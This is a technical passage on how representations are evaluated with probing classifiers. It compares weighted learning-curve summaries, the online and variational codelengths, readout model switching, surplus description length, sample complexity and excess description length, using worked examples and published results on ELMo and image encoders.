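Readers who want to know which representation is better will want a single number to compare. Any weighted average of the scores along each curve gives the same ranking if one curve is above the other at every training-set size, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights.

For example, the part-of-speech curves for layers 0 and 1 of Zhang and Bowman's random encoder cross between 1 and 10 percent of the training sentences. The table gives five summaries of each layer's scores at the three training-set sizes.

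| Summary | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights 3, 2, 1, favouring small n | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Equal weights | 85.9 | 86.2 |
| Average height over log n | 86.5 | 87.3 |
| Average height over n | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Highest score | 90.2 | 93.7 |

Layer 0 ranks first only with the first set of weights, which decrease linearly as those in WS do. The average over n gives about 91 percent of its weight to sizes between 10 and 100 percent of the sentences, so smaller sizes barely affect it. On the grid used by Talmor and colleagues, the area under the curve gives about half its weight to sizes between 2,000 and 4,000, where WS gives the least, although they describe WS as related to that area.

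A plain average also has a hidden weighting, which depends on which training-set sizes the researcher chose. *Beyond Token Scale* uses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 and 256 examples per class. Five of the seven sizes are 16 or below, so they would get 71 percent of the weight in a plain average, although they span only half of the logarithmic range. The paper corrects for this by averaging over the logarithm of n, which gives every doubling the same weight. This rule is clear, but it still assumes that going from 1 example to 2 matters as much as going from 128 to 256.

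Someone who expects to have about 500 labels can reasonably put most of the weight on scores at training-set sizes near 500. A researcher who wants to know what an encoder represents has no such target size. Yogatama and colleagues' preference for fast learners justifies giving more weight to small n, but it doesn't determine how quickly the weights should fall as n grows. Publishing the score at every size, as Zhang and Bowman do in their appendix, lets readers apply their own weights.

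## The online code: the area under the learning curve in bits

The online code also reduces a learning curve to one number, but its weights come from the problem of sending a dataset's labels to someone who already has the representations. The codelength is the number of bits needed to do this. Voita and Titov introduced the online code to probing as an alternative to accuracy, which often differs little between trained and random encoders.

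### Sending the labels

Alice has the representations of n words together with their labels, and Bob has only the representations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With K possible labels and no other information, she can use the uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label and n log₂ K bits for the dataset. If Alice and Bob both had the same trained probe, Alice could use shorter messages for the labels that the probe makes more probable, and the total would equal the probe's summed loss.

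Bob can't train a probe because he doesn't have the labels. Agreeing on an architecture with Alice doesn't solve the problem. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that a family of probability distributions, such as all the possible settings of a probe, doesn't determine a code the way a single distribution does. Alice could send the trained weights first, but that would also take bits.

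With the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree in advance on the probe's architecture, the training procedure, the random seed and a division of the data into blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S = n. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code. Both then train a probe on those labels, and because everything about the training is the same, they get identical probes. Alice encodes the second block with her copy, and Bob decodes it with his. They then train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, use it for the third block, and continue to the end of the dataset. The total length is

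L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ p̂ᵢ(yⱼ | rⱼ)

Here i runs from 1 to S − 1, p̂ᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and j runs over the labels in the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁.

Alice always encodes a label with a probe that has not trained on it, so every loss in the sum is a held-out loss. If the examples are in random order, the expected codelength of a block is its number of labels multiplied by L(tᵢ), the height of the learning curve at tᵢ. The expected total codelength is therefore the area under a step-function version of the curve, in which the loss stays at L(tᵢ) until Alice switches to the next probe.

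Voita and Titov credit the code, also called the prequential code, to a 1984 paper by Jorma Rissanen. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied it to deep networks and found that they compress image labels well despite their many parameters. The formula has no explicit penalty for a large model, so a large probe lengthens the code only if it learns more slowly. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the lack of an explicit penalty as an advantage for neural networks, where the number of parameters is a poor guide to effective complexity.

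To compare results across datasets, Voita and Titov report compression, which is the uniform codelength divided by the online codelength. A compression of 1 means the online code is no shorter than the uniform code, and higher values are better.

### An example in which the order flips

Suppose there are four possible labels, so the uniform code takes 2 bits per label. The blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. A probe trained on representation A makes useful predictions early but improves little afterwards. A probe trained on representation B starts badly but ends with a lower loss. The last row of the table adds a fifth block, which extends the dataset to 1,600 labels.

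| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | A: loss per label | A: bits | B: loss per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.45 | 180 | 0.3 | 120 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.42 | 336 | 0.15 | 120 |

For 800 labels, A needs 540 bits and B needs 630, so A has the shorter code. For 1,600 labels, A needs 876 bits and B needs 750, so B has the shorter code. The ranking by compression also reverses, from 3.0 for A and 2.5 for B with 800 labels to 3.7 for A and 4.3 for B with 1,600. Like accuracy, codelength depends on n, although in a different way.

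The ranking by online code length also changes later than the ranking by loss. B already has the lower loss when the probe has trained on 400 labels, but its code is then 150 bits longer than A's, and it becomes shorter only after about 1,130 labels. With a dataset of 800 labels, a researcher would choose B by the held-out loss of a probe trained on all of them, but A by the online code.

The approximation that Viering and Loog cite for the learning curve, H + k/(2n), makes it possible to estimate this delay in larger datasets. If Alice and Bob retrained after every label, adding up the curve would give a codelength of about

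nH + (k/2) ln n

in nats, where H is the lowest loss the probe can reach and k is its number of weights. The first term is the cost of the labels under the best possible probe, and the second is the cost of having to learn that probe. The second term grows much more slowly than the first, so in a large enough dataset the representation with the lower final loss always has the shorter code. In the earlier example with vectors of 300 and 768 numbers, the learning curves crossed at about 112,000 labelled words. If no label ever costs more than it would under the uniform code, the codelengths cross at roughly 580,000.

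Retraining only when the dataset has doubled makes the learning term about 1.44 times as large, because Alice keeps using an outdated probe until the end of each block. Shorter blocks therefore give shorter codes but require more training runs.

### How much each training-set size counts

Voita and Titov divide each dataset into eleven blocks. The first ends at 0.1 percent of the data, and each later endpoint is about double the one before, up to 100 percent. The last block contains half the labels, and Alice encodes all of them with a probe trained on the other half. The block before it contains a quarter of the labels, and the first eight together contain only an eighth. The training-set sizes are spaced logarithmically, but each is weighted by the number of labels in the next block, so the code is close to a plain average over n.

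Losses are high on small training sets, which partly compensates for their low weight. On the larger of Voita and Titov's two part-of-speech datasets, the first 0.1 percent of the labels account for about 6 percent of the codelength for ELMo's layer 1. But Alice sends that block with the uniform code, so it takes the same number of bits for every representation and cannot affect their order.

Because the block sizes are percentages of the dataset, the first trained probe gets very different amounts of data on different tasks. The larger part-of-speech dataset has 2,070,382 training targets, so the first probe trains on about 2,070 of them. Relation classification has 6,851, so the first probe trains on about 7, fewer than the 19 possible labels. The last probe used for encoding trains on about a million words for part of speech and 3,400 examples for relations. The difference between a compression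 of 59 on part of speech and 3 on relations therefore partly reflects the different ranges of training-set size.

A reversal at small n can also fall within the first block. Whitney and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking of ELMo's layers 0 and 1 reverses near 461 labelled words. In Voita and Titov's smaller part-of-speech dataset, which has 950,028 words, the first trained probe is already trained on 950 words.

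### Trained and random encoders

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a random encoder on seven of Tenney and colleagues' tasks. Like the random encoder Tenney and colleagues used, theirs keeps the trained layer 0. The table gives results for layer 1, with codelengths in kilobits (1,024 bits each, judging by the published compression figures). The last two columns, calculated from the others, divide the random encoder's error rate and codelength by the trained encoder's.

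| Task | Accuracy: trained | Accuracy: random | Code: layer 0 | Code: trained | Code: random | Error ratio | Code ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 462 | 192 | 294 | 1.95 | 1.53 |
| Constituents | 86.4 | 77.6 | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Dependencies | 94.0 | 90.3 | 175 | 74 | 106 | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| Named entities | 95.0 | 93.5 | 40 | 27 | 35 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
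| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 381 | 212 | 365 | 1.93 | 1.72 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 60 | 51 | 65 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Relation classification | 75.2 | 69.1 | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

On part of speech, the two encoders differ by only 2.1 accuracy points, but the codelength is 294 kilobits for the random encoder and 192 for the trained one. Voita and Titov take differences like this as evidence that codelength distinguishes the encoders where accuracy does not. However, much of the contrast comes from comparing a ratio of codelengths with a difference between two accuracies near 100%. The random encoder's code is 1.53 times as long, but its probe also makes 1.95 times as many errors. The codelength ratio is clearly larger than the error ratio on only two of the seven tasks, constituents and relation classification. A researcher reporting error rates would have found a gap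 of similar size without the code, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra obtained wide gaps in accuracy by filtering the test sets.

Voita and Titov also write that the random encoder gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. They measure this gain by how much compression rises over layer 0. On part of speech, it rises by 14 for the random encoder and 34 for the trained one. But measured in bits, the random encoder gains 62 percent as much, saving 168 kilobits over layer 0 compared with the trained encoder's 270. The compression ratio makes the trained encoder's lead look larger because equal savings raise the ratio more as the code gets shorter.

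On coreference, the random encoder's code is longer than layer 0's (65 kilobits against 60), even though its final accuracy is slightly higher. This is an exception to Voita and Titov's statement that random layers with context beat layer 0 on both of their codes. The code may be longer because the random mixing of words slowed the probe's learning at first, as it seems to have done in Zhang and Bowman's smallest training sets.

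### Random labels, probe settings and seeds

The code makes a clearer difference on Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which each distinct word has a random tag. Voita and Titov used the smaller part-of-speech dataset and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random tags | Code: real tags (kilobits) | Code: random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
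| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the code for the random tags is nearly twice as long. Layer 0 identifies only the word itself. That is enough to predict a random tag once the probe has learned the word, but it is not always enough to predict the real tag. However, the probe has to learn the random tags word by word, and Alice needs more bits to send the tags of words it has not yet learned. The real tags follow regularities shared across words, so the probe predicts them well much earlier.

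Codelength and accuracy measure different things, although Voita and Titov describe the codelength as correct here and the accuracy as wrong. With enough data, layer 0 does determine the random tags better than the real ones. If the dataset kept growing, the order of the codelengths might also reverse, as it does for A and B in the example, although new words would keep lengthening the code for the random tags.

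They repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code was longer for the random tags with all ten. The order of the layers on the real tags was also stable, with codes of 87 to 96 kilobits for layer 1 and 107 to 116 for layer 2.

The codelengths for the random tags varied much more, from 477 to 790 kilobits on layer 1, and were longest for the smallest probes. Subtracting the real codelength from the random one, to get an equivalent of selectivity in bits, would again give a number that depends heavily on the probe. All ten probes were also neural networks with at least one hidden layer, so the stability may not extend to a change of classifier as large as those that reordered Eger and colleagues' encoders.

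Changing the random seed can change which layer has the higher accuracy. Layer 1 scored 97.48 and layer 2 scored 97.31 with one seed, but they scored 97.38 and 97.48 with another. The two layers' codelengths stayed well apart across five seeds, probably partly because the codelength adds up ten trained probes' losses on about 950,000 words, while accuracy counts one probe's errors on 56,684 test words. The codelength also includes losses from earlier on the learning curve, where layer 1's advantage seems to be larger. Layer 2's code is 20 percent longer than layer 1's, although its probe makes only 8 percent more errors in the main experiment.

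### Sending the probe explicitly

Voita and Titov tested a second method, the variational code, in which Alice does send the probe's weights. Sending each weight to many decimal places would be very expensive, and most weights do not need that precision. The method therefore replaces the exact weights with a probability distribution β over them, and a weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions costs few bits. The codelength is

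L_var = KL(β ‖ α) + E[summed loss of a probe drawn from β]

where α is a distribution over the weights that Alice and Bob have agreed on in advance. KL(β ‖ α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β departs from α and gives the cost of describing the probe. Training minimises the whole sum, which amounts to maximising a lower bound on the Bayesian evidence.

The variant that Voita and Titov chose also removes units the probe does not need, so the size of the trained probe shows how complex a rule the task required. For ELMo's layer 0, training cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 on the real tags, and to 214 and 137 on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had looked for a suitable probe size by trying several, whereas here training determines the size.

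The online code never transmits a probe, but Voita and Titov estimate how many bits of the codelength correspond to one. They assign the summed loss of a probe trained on all the labels to the data, and the rest of the codelength to the model. The model's codelength, too, is much larger for the random tags. They conclude that needing little data and needing only a small probe both reflect the strength of the regularity linking representations and labels.

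The variational and online codes agree closely on part of speech. With real tags, the variational code takes 163, 85 and 103 kilobits for layers 0, 1 and 2, and the online code takes 173, 96 and 115. Voita and Titov call this agreement surprising because Blier and Ollivier had found that variational methods compressed image labels much worse than the online code did, even though variational training directly minimises a codelength. They suggest that the particular variational method Blier and Ollivier used may explain the earlier result.

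The two codes agree less on other tasks. Voita and Titov write that ELMo's layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task, which is true of the variational code but not of the online code. For named entities, the variational code takes 27 kilobits on layer 1 and 30 on layer 2, while the online code takes 27 and 26. For relation classification, the variational code takes 8.0 and 8.4 kilobits, and the online code 8.8 and 8.6. Accuracy is also higher on layer 2, by 0.3 points for named entities and 1.8 for relation classification. The online code is shorter on layer 2 by only about 2 percent or less, and these tasks have no repeated seeds, so it is safest to treat the layers as nearly tied.

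The two codes disagree more on coreference. On layer 2, the variational code is shorter for the random encoder than for the trained one, 54.3 kilobits against 56.8. The online code is shorter for the trained encoder, 55 kilobits against 65. A researcher who used only the variational code would have concluded that training had made layer 2 slightly worse for coreference.

### Encoders trained on different amounts of text

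If codelength measures how accessible a property is, it might keep improving after accuracy has levelled off. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) expected this pattern in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (This is a different Zhang from the one in Zhang and Bowman.) They probed three RoBERTa models at each of four pretraining sizes (1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words), along with the standard RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words, and three random versions. For each task, the probe's training-set size, n, was the same for all encoders.

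They ran all ten of Tenney and colleagues' tasks twice, once with an ordinary probe scored by F1 and once with the online code, using Voita and Titov's blocks. They rescaled each measure to run from 0 for the worst encoder to 1 for the best, then plotted both against the number of words used to train the encoder. The two curves showed "no obvious difference". Both rose fastest between 1 million and 10 million words and improved little beyond 100 million.

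Zhang and colleagues traced the similarity to the two parts of the codelength, one for the data and one for the model. On most tasks, the data part, which is the loss of a probe trained on the full dataset, varied much more between encoders than the model part did. The total therefore mostly followed this loss, which follows F1. This is expected from the formula nH + (k/2) ln n when n is large and the encoders differ clearly in H.

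The model codelength was also not a reliable measure of accessibility on its own. It was generally lowest for the random encoders, because a probe that learns almost nothing takes few bits to describe. On many tasks it fell again once the encoder had trained on enough text, which may mean the properties had become easier to extract, but the pattern was inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues caution that their result does not show that accessibility and accuracy improve together, because the method may have failed to separate them.

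Their finding limits the case for the online code. The code adds most when two probes reach similar final losses at different speeds, or when the slower one ends up ahead, as with the random tags on layer 0. When one encoder is better throughout, the code gives the same ranking as accuracy and takes ten extra training runs to compute.

### Changing the probe as data accumulates

Voita and Titov's code uses the same probe architecture for every block. A linear probe may predict best after 100 labels and a network with several hidden layers after 100,000, so any fixed choice uses more bits than necessary at some training-set sizes. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, let the code switch probes as the training set grows. Their codelength is approximately the area under the curve that follows the lowest of the probes' learning curves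 at each training-set size.

Alice and Bob train all the candidate probes in parallel and combine their predictions in a weighted average. After each label, they raise the weight of the probes that gave it a high probability and lower the weight of the others. Both know all the earlier labels, so they compute the same weights without exchanging anything else.

A simple average of this kind adapts too slowly. Suppose A and B in the worked example are two probes on the same representation. B has the lower loss from label 401 onwards, but at label 800 its total code length is still 90 bits longer than A's, so its weight is 2⁻⁹⁰ times A's. The average's predictions stay close to A's until B's total has caught up. Li and colleagues call this the catch-up phenomenon. Over 1,600 labels, the simple average uses at most 751 bits, one more than B alone.

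Li and colleagues solve the problem with a rule called fixed share, which assumes a small probability at every label that the best probe has just changed. In their version, this probability falls as data accumulates. The rule keeps every probe's weight from becoming negligible, so a probe that starts to do well soon gets most of the weight. In the example, using A for the first 400 labels and B for the rest takes 600 bits. Under the bound that Li and colleagues cite, not knowing when to switch adds at most about 13 bits, so the code takes at most about 613, compared with 750 for B alone.

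They also drop the large blocks and update the probes continually on small batches of new and old examples, because computing the weights requires a prediction at every label. They note that this gives shorter codes than training on a few large blocks, citing earlier work by Bornschein and colleagues.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues compared six image encoders on 19 datasets, using probes with up to seven hidden layers. They ranked the encoders on each dataset and averaged the ranks. A ResNet-50 network trained on labelled photographs came third by the accuracy of a linear probe, fifth by the accuracy of the best probe with hidden layers, and sixth by codelength. They present such changes as a reason not to rely on a single probe. But their significance test could not separate the average ranks of the lower-placed encoders, so it does not establish that the ResNet-50 is the worst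 of the six.

The codes also show which kind of probe suits each dataset. Linear probes and small networks were usually enough for everyday photographs, while tasks such as estimating an object's distance or orientation often needed deeper probes. On a dataset of tissue images, a network trained from scratch overtook a linear probe on a pretrained encoder after about 150,000 examples. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, adjusting the encoder's weights began to help only after about 800,000 examples.

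Switching makes the codelength depend less on the choice of probe, but it still depends on the size of the dataset. It also depends on the order of the examples, because a different order gives the probes different training sets. Li and colleagues report that the order caused little trouble in practice. Researchers with small datasets can check its effect by shuffling the examples and recomputing the codelength several times.

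### Recent uses

Researchers still use the online code, mostly to compare layers and trained models. *PolyPythias* (2025) tracks language models of several sizes and random seeds through training, and reports the ratio between the codelength for each model's representations and the codelength for random ones. This ratio begins to improve at around 1,000 training steps and settles at around 10,000, much as the F1 score does.

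Researchers have also applied the code to more than the layers of language models. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) use it to judge methods that highlight the words behind a model's answer. Their probe uses a method's highest importance scores to predict whether the model answered from the supplied text or from memory. They added the code because they consider an estimate of mutual information prone to overfitting, but the two measures showed similar trends.

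Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, probe a time-series forecasting model for information about a wave's frequency. They try 100 combinations of probe settings and keep the one with the shortest code. Strictly, Alice would have to tell Bob which combination she chose, but that takes only about 7 bits. As a control, they give every example a random label, so that even a probe that memorises its training data cannot shorten the code.

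They also note that raw codelengths from datasets of different sizes are not comparable, and report the share of the uniform codelength that the probe saves. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) instead divides the uniform codelength by the online one, as Voita and Titov do, to compare languages with different amounts of data. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) also uses the word "compression" but divides the online codelength by the uniform one, so a lower value is better. For representation A with 800 labels, the three conventions give 0.66, 2.96 and 0.34.

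All three scores correct for the number of labels to send, but not for the effect of n on how well the probe predicts them. With 1,600 labels from the same source, representation A's scores would be 0.73, 3.65 and 0.27. A language with twice as much labelled data can therefore appear to have better-encoded sounds even if its learning curve is identical. Cutting every dataset to the same number of labels, with blocks that end at the same counts, would remove this difference. The researcher would still have to choose that number, which is why Whitney and colleagues fix a target loss instead.

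## Measuring the data needed to reach a target loss

Whitney and colleagues object that accuracy, held-out loss and codelength are all specific to a labelled dataset of a particular size, while someone who later uses the representation may have more or fewer labels. They therefore choose a loss that counts as solving the task and measure how much data a probe needs to reach it.

Whitney and colleagues also object that the existing measures always produce a ranking, even when no probe has learned the task. With 60 labelled digits, even the best representation, the variational autoencoder (VAE), had a loss equivalent to always giving the correct digit a probability of one half. They point out that researchers often have an unstated minimum performance in mind, below which a ranking means little.

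Another problem with codelength is that it grows without bound as the dataset grows if the labels are not perfectly predictable. If the lowest possible loss is 0.1 bits per label, Alice must send at least 100,000 more bits for every additional million labels, even after the probe has nothing left to learn. The total therefore increasingly reflects label noise instead of the difficulty of learning the task.

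### Two measures with a target

Let ε be the target loss. The ε-sample complexity is the smallest training-set size at which the probe's expected loss reaches it:

εSC = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }

Surplus description length (SDL) adds up the loss above the target over all training-set sizes:

SDL(ε) = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε), for n = 1, 2, 3, …

On a plot of the learning curve, ε is a horizontal line. The curve meets this line at the ε-sample complexity, and the area between the curve and the line is the surplus. For Alice and Bob, the surplus is the number of extra bits they use because they did not start with a probe whose loss was ε.

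Whitney and colleagues first define the surplus relative to H, the lowest loss that any predictor could reach from the original inputs. They describe this surplus as bounded, but for many probes it is unbounded. If the learning curve follows the approximation H + k/(2n), the loss above H is k/(2n), and the sum of these terms grows slowly but without limit. A target ε above H avoids this, because the curve reaches it at n = k/(2(ε − H)) and every later term is zero. H is also very hard to estimate, so in practice Whitney and colleagues use a chosen target.

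The table applies both measures to representations A and B from the online-code example. After 0, 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples, A's losses were 2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.42 bits, and B's were 2, 1.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.15 bits.

| Target loss (bits) | A: examples needed | B: examples needed | A: surplus (bits) | B: surplus (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 400 | 160 | 310 |
| 0.42 | 800 | 400 | 204 | 342 |
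| 0.40 | more than 800 | 400 | more than 236 | 350 |

With a target of 0.50, A's loss is 1.5 bits above the target on each of the first 100 labels, for a surplus of 150 bits. It is 0.1 bits above on each of the next 100, which brings the surplus to 160 bits, and A reaches the target at 200 examples. With a target of 0.40, A's loss is still 0.02 bits too high after 800 examples. The surplus over all 1,600 labels is 236 bits, and its final value is unknown without later measurements.

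At a target loss of 0.50, A is better on both measures. At 0.42, B reaches the target with half as many examples, but A has the smaller surplus because its loss was much lower early on. At 0.40, B needs fewer examples, but it is unclear which has the smaller surplus, because B's is 350 and A's is only known to be at least 236. If A's loss stayed at 0.42, its surplus would pass B's after another 5,700 examples, but if its loss soon fell to 0.40, its surplus would remain smaller.

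Sample complexity therefore replaces the arbitrary choice of training-set size n with an arbitrary choice of target loss ε. The two learning curves cross at a loss between 0.45 and 0.50 bits, so sample complexity favours A for targets above the crossing and B for targets below it. For a given target, however, Whitney and colleagues' measure gives an answer that does not depend on the size of the available dataset. More labels can reverse a ranking by accuracy or codelength. With sample complexity, they can replace a lower bound with a definite value, but apart from estimation error they cannot reverse the order of two definite values.

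### Estimating the measures

The surplus is a sum over infinitely many training-set sizes, so Whitney and colleagues assume that a probe's expected loss never rises with more data. This assumption makes every term zero once the loss reaches the target. They measure the loss on a logarithmic grid of training-set sizes and treat it as constant from each size to the next, as in the online code. If the loss is still above the target at the largest size, they report both measures as lower bounds.

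The assumption can fail. For example, the loss of a linear model with no penalty on large weights can peak when the number of examples is close to the number of weights. If a learning curve reached the target before such a peak, stopping there would miss the surplus that the peak adds.

Treating the loss as constant between measurements also overestimates the surplus, because the loss normally falls between them. A reported lower bound is therefore strictly valid only for a code that retrains the probe at the measured sizes. If Alice and Bob also retrained at 900 examples and A's loss had reached 0.40 by then, A's surplus would be 222 bits, below the reported lower bound of 236.

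Whitney and colleagues propose a recursive search for ε-sample complexity. The researcher divides the range of training-set sizes into ten intervals, finds the one in which the loss first reaches the target, and divides that interval into ten again. Three rounds narrow the answer to within a thousandth of the original range. The search works with any score that improves steadily with data, so the target can also be an accuracy, such as 95 percent.

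They also prove a bound on the sampling error of the surplus. With K independent datasets of up to M examples and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is within

M √( ln(2M/δ) / (2K) )

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With K = 8, M = 1,000 and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 814, on a quantity that cannot exceed 1,000. The bound is this loose partly because it assumes that each trained probe is tested on a single example. The experiments used full test sets, so their actual error should be much smaller.

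### Results for digits and ELMo

Whitney and colleagues set the target loss at 0.1 nats in both experiments. The table gives the results for handwritten digits, with codelength and surplus in nats.

| Representation | Codelength, 60 images | Surplus, 60 images | Codelength, 31,936 images | Surplus, 31,936 images | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 94 | > 88 | 4,898 | > 1,705 | > 31,936 |
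| CIFAR network | 123 | > 117 | 2,165 | 261 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 147 | > 141 | 5,002 | 1,837 | 31,936 |

With 60 images, the VAE has the shortest code, but no representation has reached the target, so the new measures give only lower bounds. These bounds should not be used for ranking, because each is the codelength minus 6 nats (0.1 for each of the 60 labels) and the VAE would again come first.

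With 31,936 images, the CIFAR network is best on every measure, and it needs about a ninth as many examples as the raw pixels to reach the target. The measures do not agree on the order of the other two. The VAE's code is about 2 percent shorter than that of the pixels, even though its final loss is higher. The pixels do better on sample complexity, because they reach the target and the VAE does not. The VAE's surplus is known only as a lower bound, which is below the pixels' value, so the two cannot yet be ranked on surplus.

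The result for the pixels is also borderline, because their loss at 31,936 images rounds to 0.10, which is the target. To allow for noise, Whitney and colleagues' formal procedure counts the target as reached only when the measured loss is at most half of ε. In their experiments, they count any measured loss below ε. Under the stricter rule, the pixels would have only a lower bound on the number of images needed.

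The second table gives the results for part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's layers, again in nats.

| ELMo layer | Codelength, 461 words | Surplus, 461 words | Codelength, 474,838 words | Surplus, 474,838 words | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 885 | > 479 | 92,403 | > 40,883 | > 474,838 |
| 1 | 1,009 | > 529 | 52,649 | 2,765 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 1,018 | > 562 | 65,469 | 7,070 | 474,838 |

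Codelength ranks layer 0 best with 461 training words and layer 1 best with 474,838. Neither new measure gives a definite value at the smaller size. At the larger size, both rank layer 1 above layer 2, while layer 0 has not reached the target loss.

The sample complexities of layers 1 and 2 are almost exactly a quarter and a half of the 950,028 labelled words in the dataset. This suggests that the measured sizes doubled at each step in this range, although Whitney and colleagues describe adding a finer set of sizes around the target. If the sizes did double, layer 1 needs between about 119,000 and 238,000 words and layer 2 between about 238,000 and 475,000, so layer 2 could need barely more data than layer 1 or nearly four times as much.

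The ELMo surpluses also do not match the codelengths. Subtracting a target of 0.1 nats can lower the total by at most 0.1 nats per label, or 47,484 nats for 474,838 labels. Layer 2's surplus should therefore be at least 17,985 nats, but the published value is 7,070. The values for the other layers are too low as well. A finer grid gives a smaller area, so the mismatch may arise because Whitney and colleagues used different grids for the two measures. Both measures rank the layers in the same order at this size, but the published surpluses are not reliable as exact amounts.

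### Choosing the target

Whitney and colleagues recommend that benchmarks for representations specify a task, a target loss and a standard probe with its training procedure. They suggest setting the target to the validation loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs of the full dataset. In a blog post about the work, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) add a small allowance to this loss for estimation error. Some predictor can then reach the target from the raw inputs, but a representation that has discarded too much information may still fail to reach it.

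Under this method, the target depends on the size of the dataset. If the probe on raw pixels had set the target for digits, ε would have been 1.54 nats with 60 images and 0.10 nats with 31,936. But once a benchmark's target is published, later researchers can use that target with datasets of any size.

In practical applications, the system's requirements can determine the target. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an object detector that is good enough if it is right in 80 percent of video frames. The best representation is then the one that reaches 80 percent with the fewest labels. They accept that comparing scores at a fixed n might be reasonable if only a fixed set of data will ever be available.

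A researcher who wants to know what an encoder represents has no such requirement for setting the target, and the choice of target can determine which representation appears to need the least data. With a target of 0.75 nats instead of 0.1, the VAE would have needed at most 60 images, fewer than either of the other representations. With a target of 0.8 nats for ELMo, layer 0 would have reached it by 461 words, but layer 2 would not have.

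The number of examples needed is also very sensitive to the target when the target is close to the lowest reachable loss. In the earlier example of a linear probe with 14,448 weights and a lowest loss of 0.20 nats, the approximation gives 361,200 examples for a target of 0.22 and 722,400 for a target of 0.21. Reporting the sample complexity for several targets would show this sensitivity, and with enough targets it would reproduce the learning curve with its axes swapped.

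Both measures still depend on the probe and how it is trained, as does the ranking in the parity example. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several probes, perhaps by switching between them as the data grows. Li and colleagues later did this for codelength. A researcher could likewise calculate the surplus from the combined learning curve, though the result would still depend on which probes were included.

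### Excess description length

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, published in January 2026, avoids both the unknown lowest loss and the choice of a target. It subtracts the loss that the final model actually achieves on test data:

EDL = L_online − n · L_test

Here L_online is the online codelength of n labels, and L_test is the average test loss per label after training on all of them. The horizontal line is now at the learning curve's height at n. The difference is the part of Alice's message that has improved Bob's predictions on new data, as opposed to the codelength that new labels would still require.

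The paper develops the measure for fine-tuning, in which training changes a language model's weights, but the formula also applies to a probe on a fixed encoder. The measure resembles Voita and Titov's estimate of how many bits of the codelength correspond to the probe. Their estimate subtracts the final probe's loss on its training labels, so it would be large for a probe that memorised them. Excess description length uses test loss instead, which memorising does not improve. If every example has an independent random label, the excess is close to zero however long training continues.

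Researchers can calculate the excess for any dataset from the training losses and a test set. The paper also proves that it cannot be negative on average, provided that no training update raises the expected loss. But a smaller excess does not mean a better representation, as A and B show:

| Labels | A: excess (bits) | A: excess per label | B: excess (bits) | B: excess per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
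| 100 | 140 | 1.40 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 190 | 0.95 |
| 400 | 180 | 0.45 | 390 | 0.98 |
| 800 | 204 | 0.26 | 510 | 0.64 |

With 100 labels, B has the smaller excess because its probe has learned very little. An excess of zero can mean that the probe predicted well from the start or that it never learned anything, so interpreting it also requires the test loss.

The measure again depends on n. In the table, the order of A and B reverses between 100 and 200 labels, and both totals keep growing. For a learning curve of the form H + k/(2n), the excess is about (k/2)(ln n − 1) nats, so it rises by about 0.35k nats each time the dataset doubles. The paper's abstract describes the measure as converging, with unlimited data, to surplus description length relative to the lowest loss the model can reach. The paper's theorem shows only that the difference per label shrinks to zero, and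 for this curve the totals remain k/2 nats apart.

The paper treats some of the dependence on n as informative. One of its toy models has K equally common concepts, and the loss on each concept falls by Δ once the learner has seen one example of it. The expected excess is then about

KΔ [ 1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K) ]

The excess per label rises until n is about 1.8K, when the learner has seen most of the concepts, and then falls because new examples are mostly redundant. Hewitt and Liang's control task has a similar structure, with words as the concepts, although some words are much more common than others.

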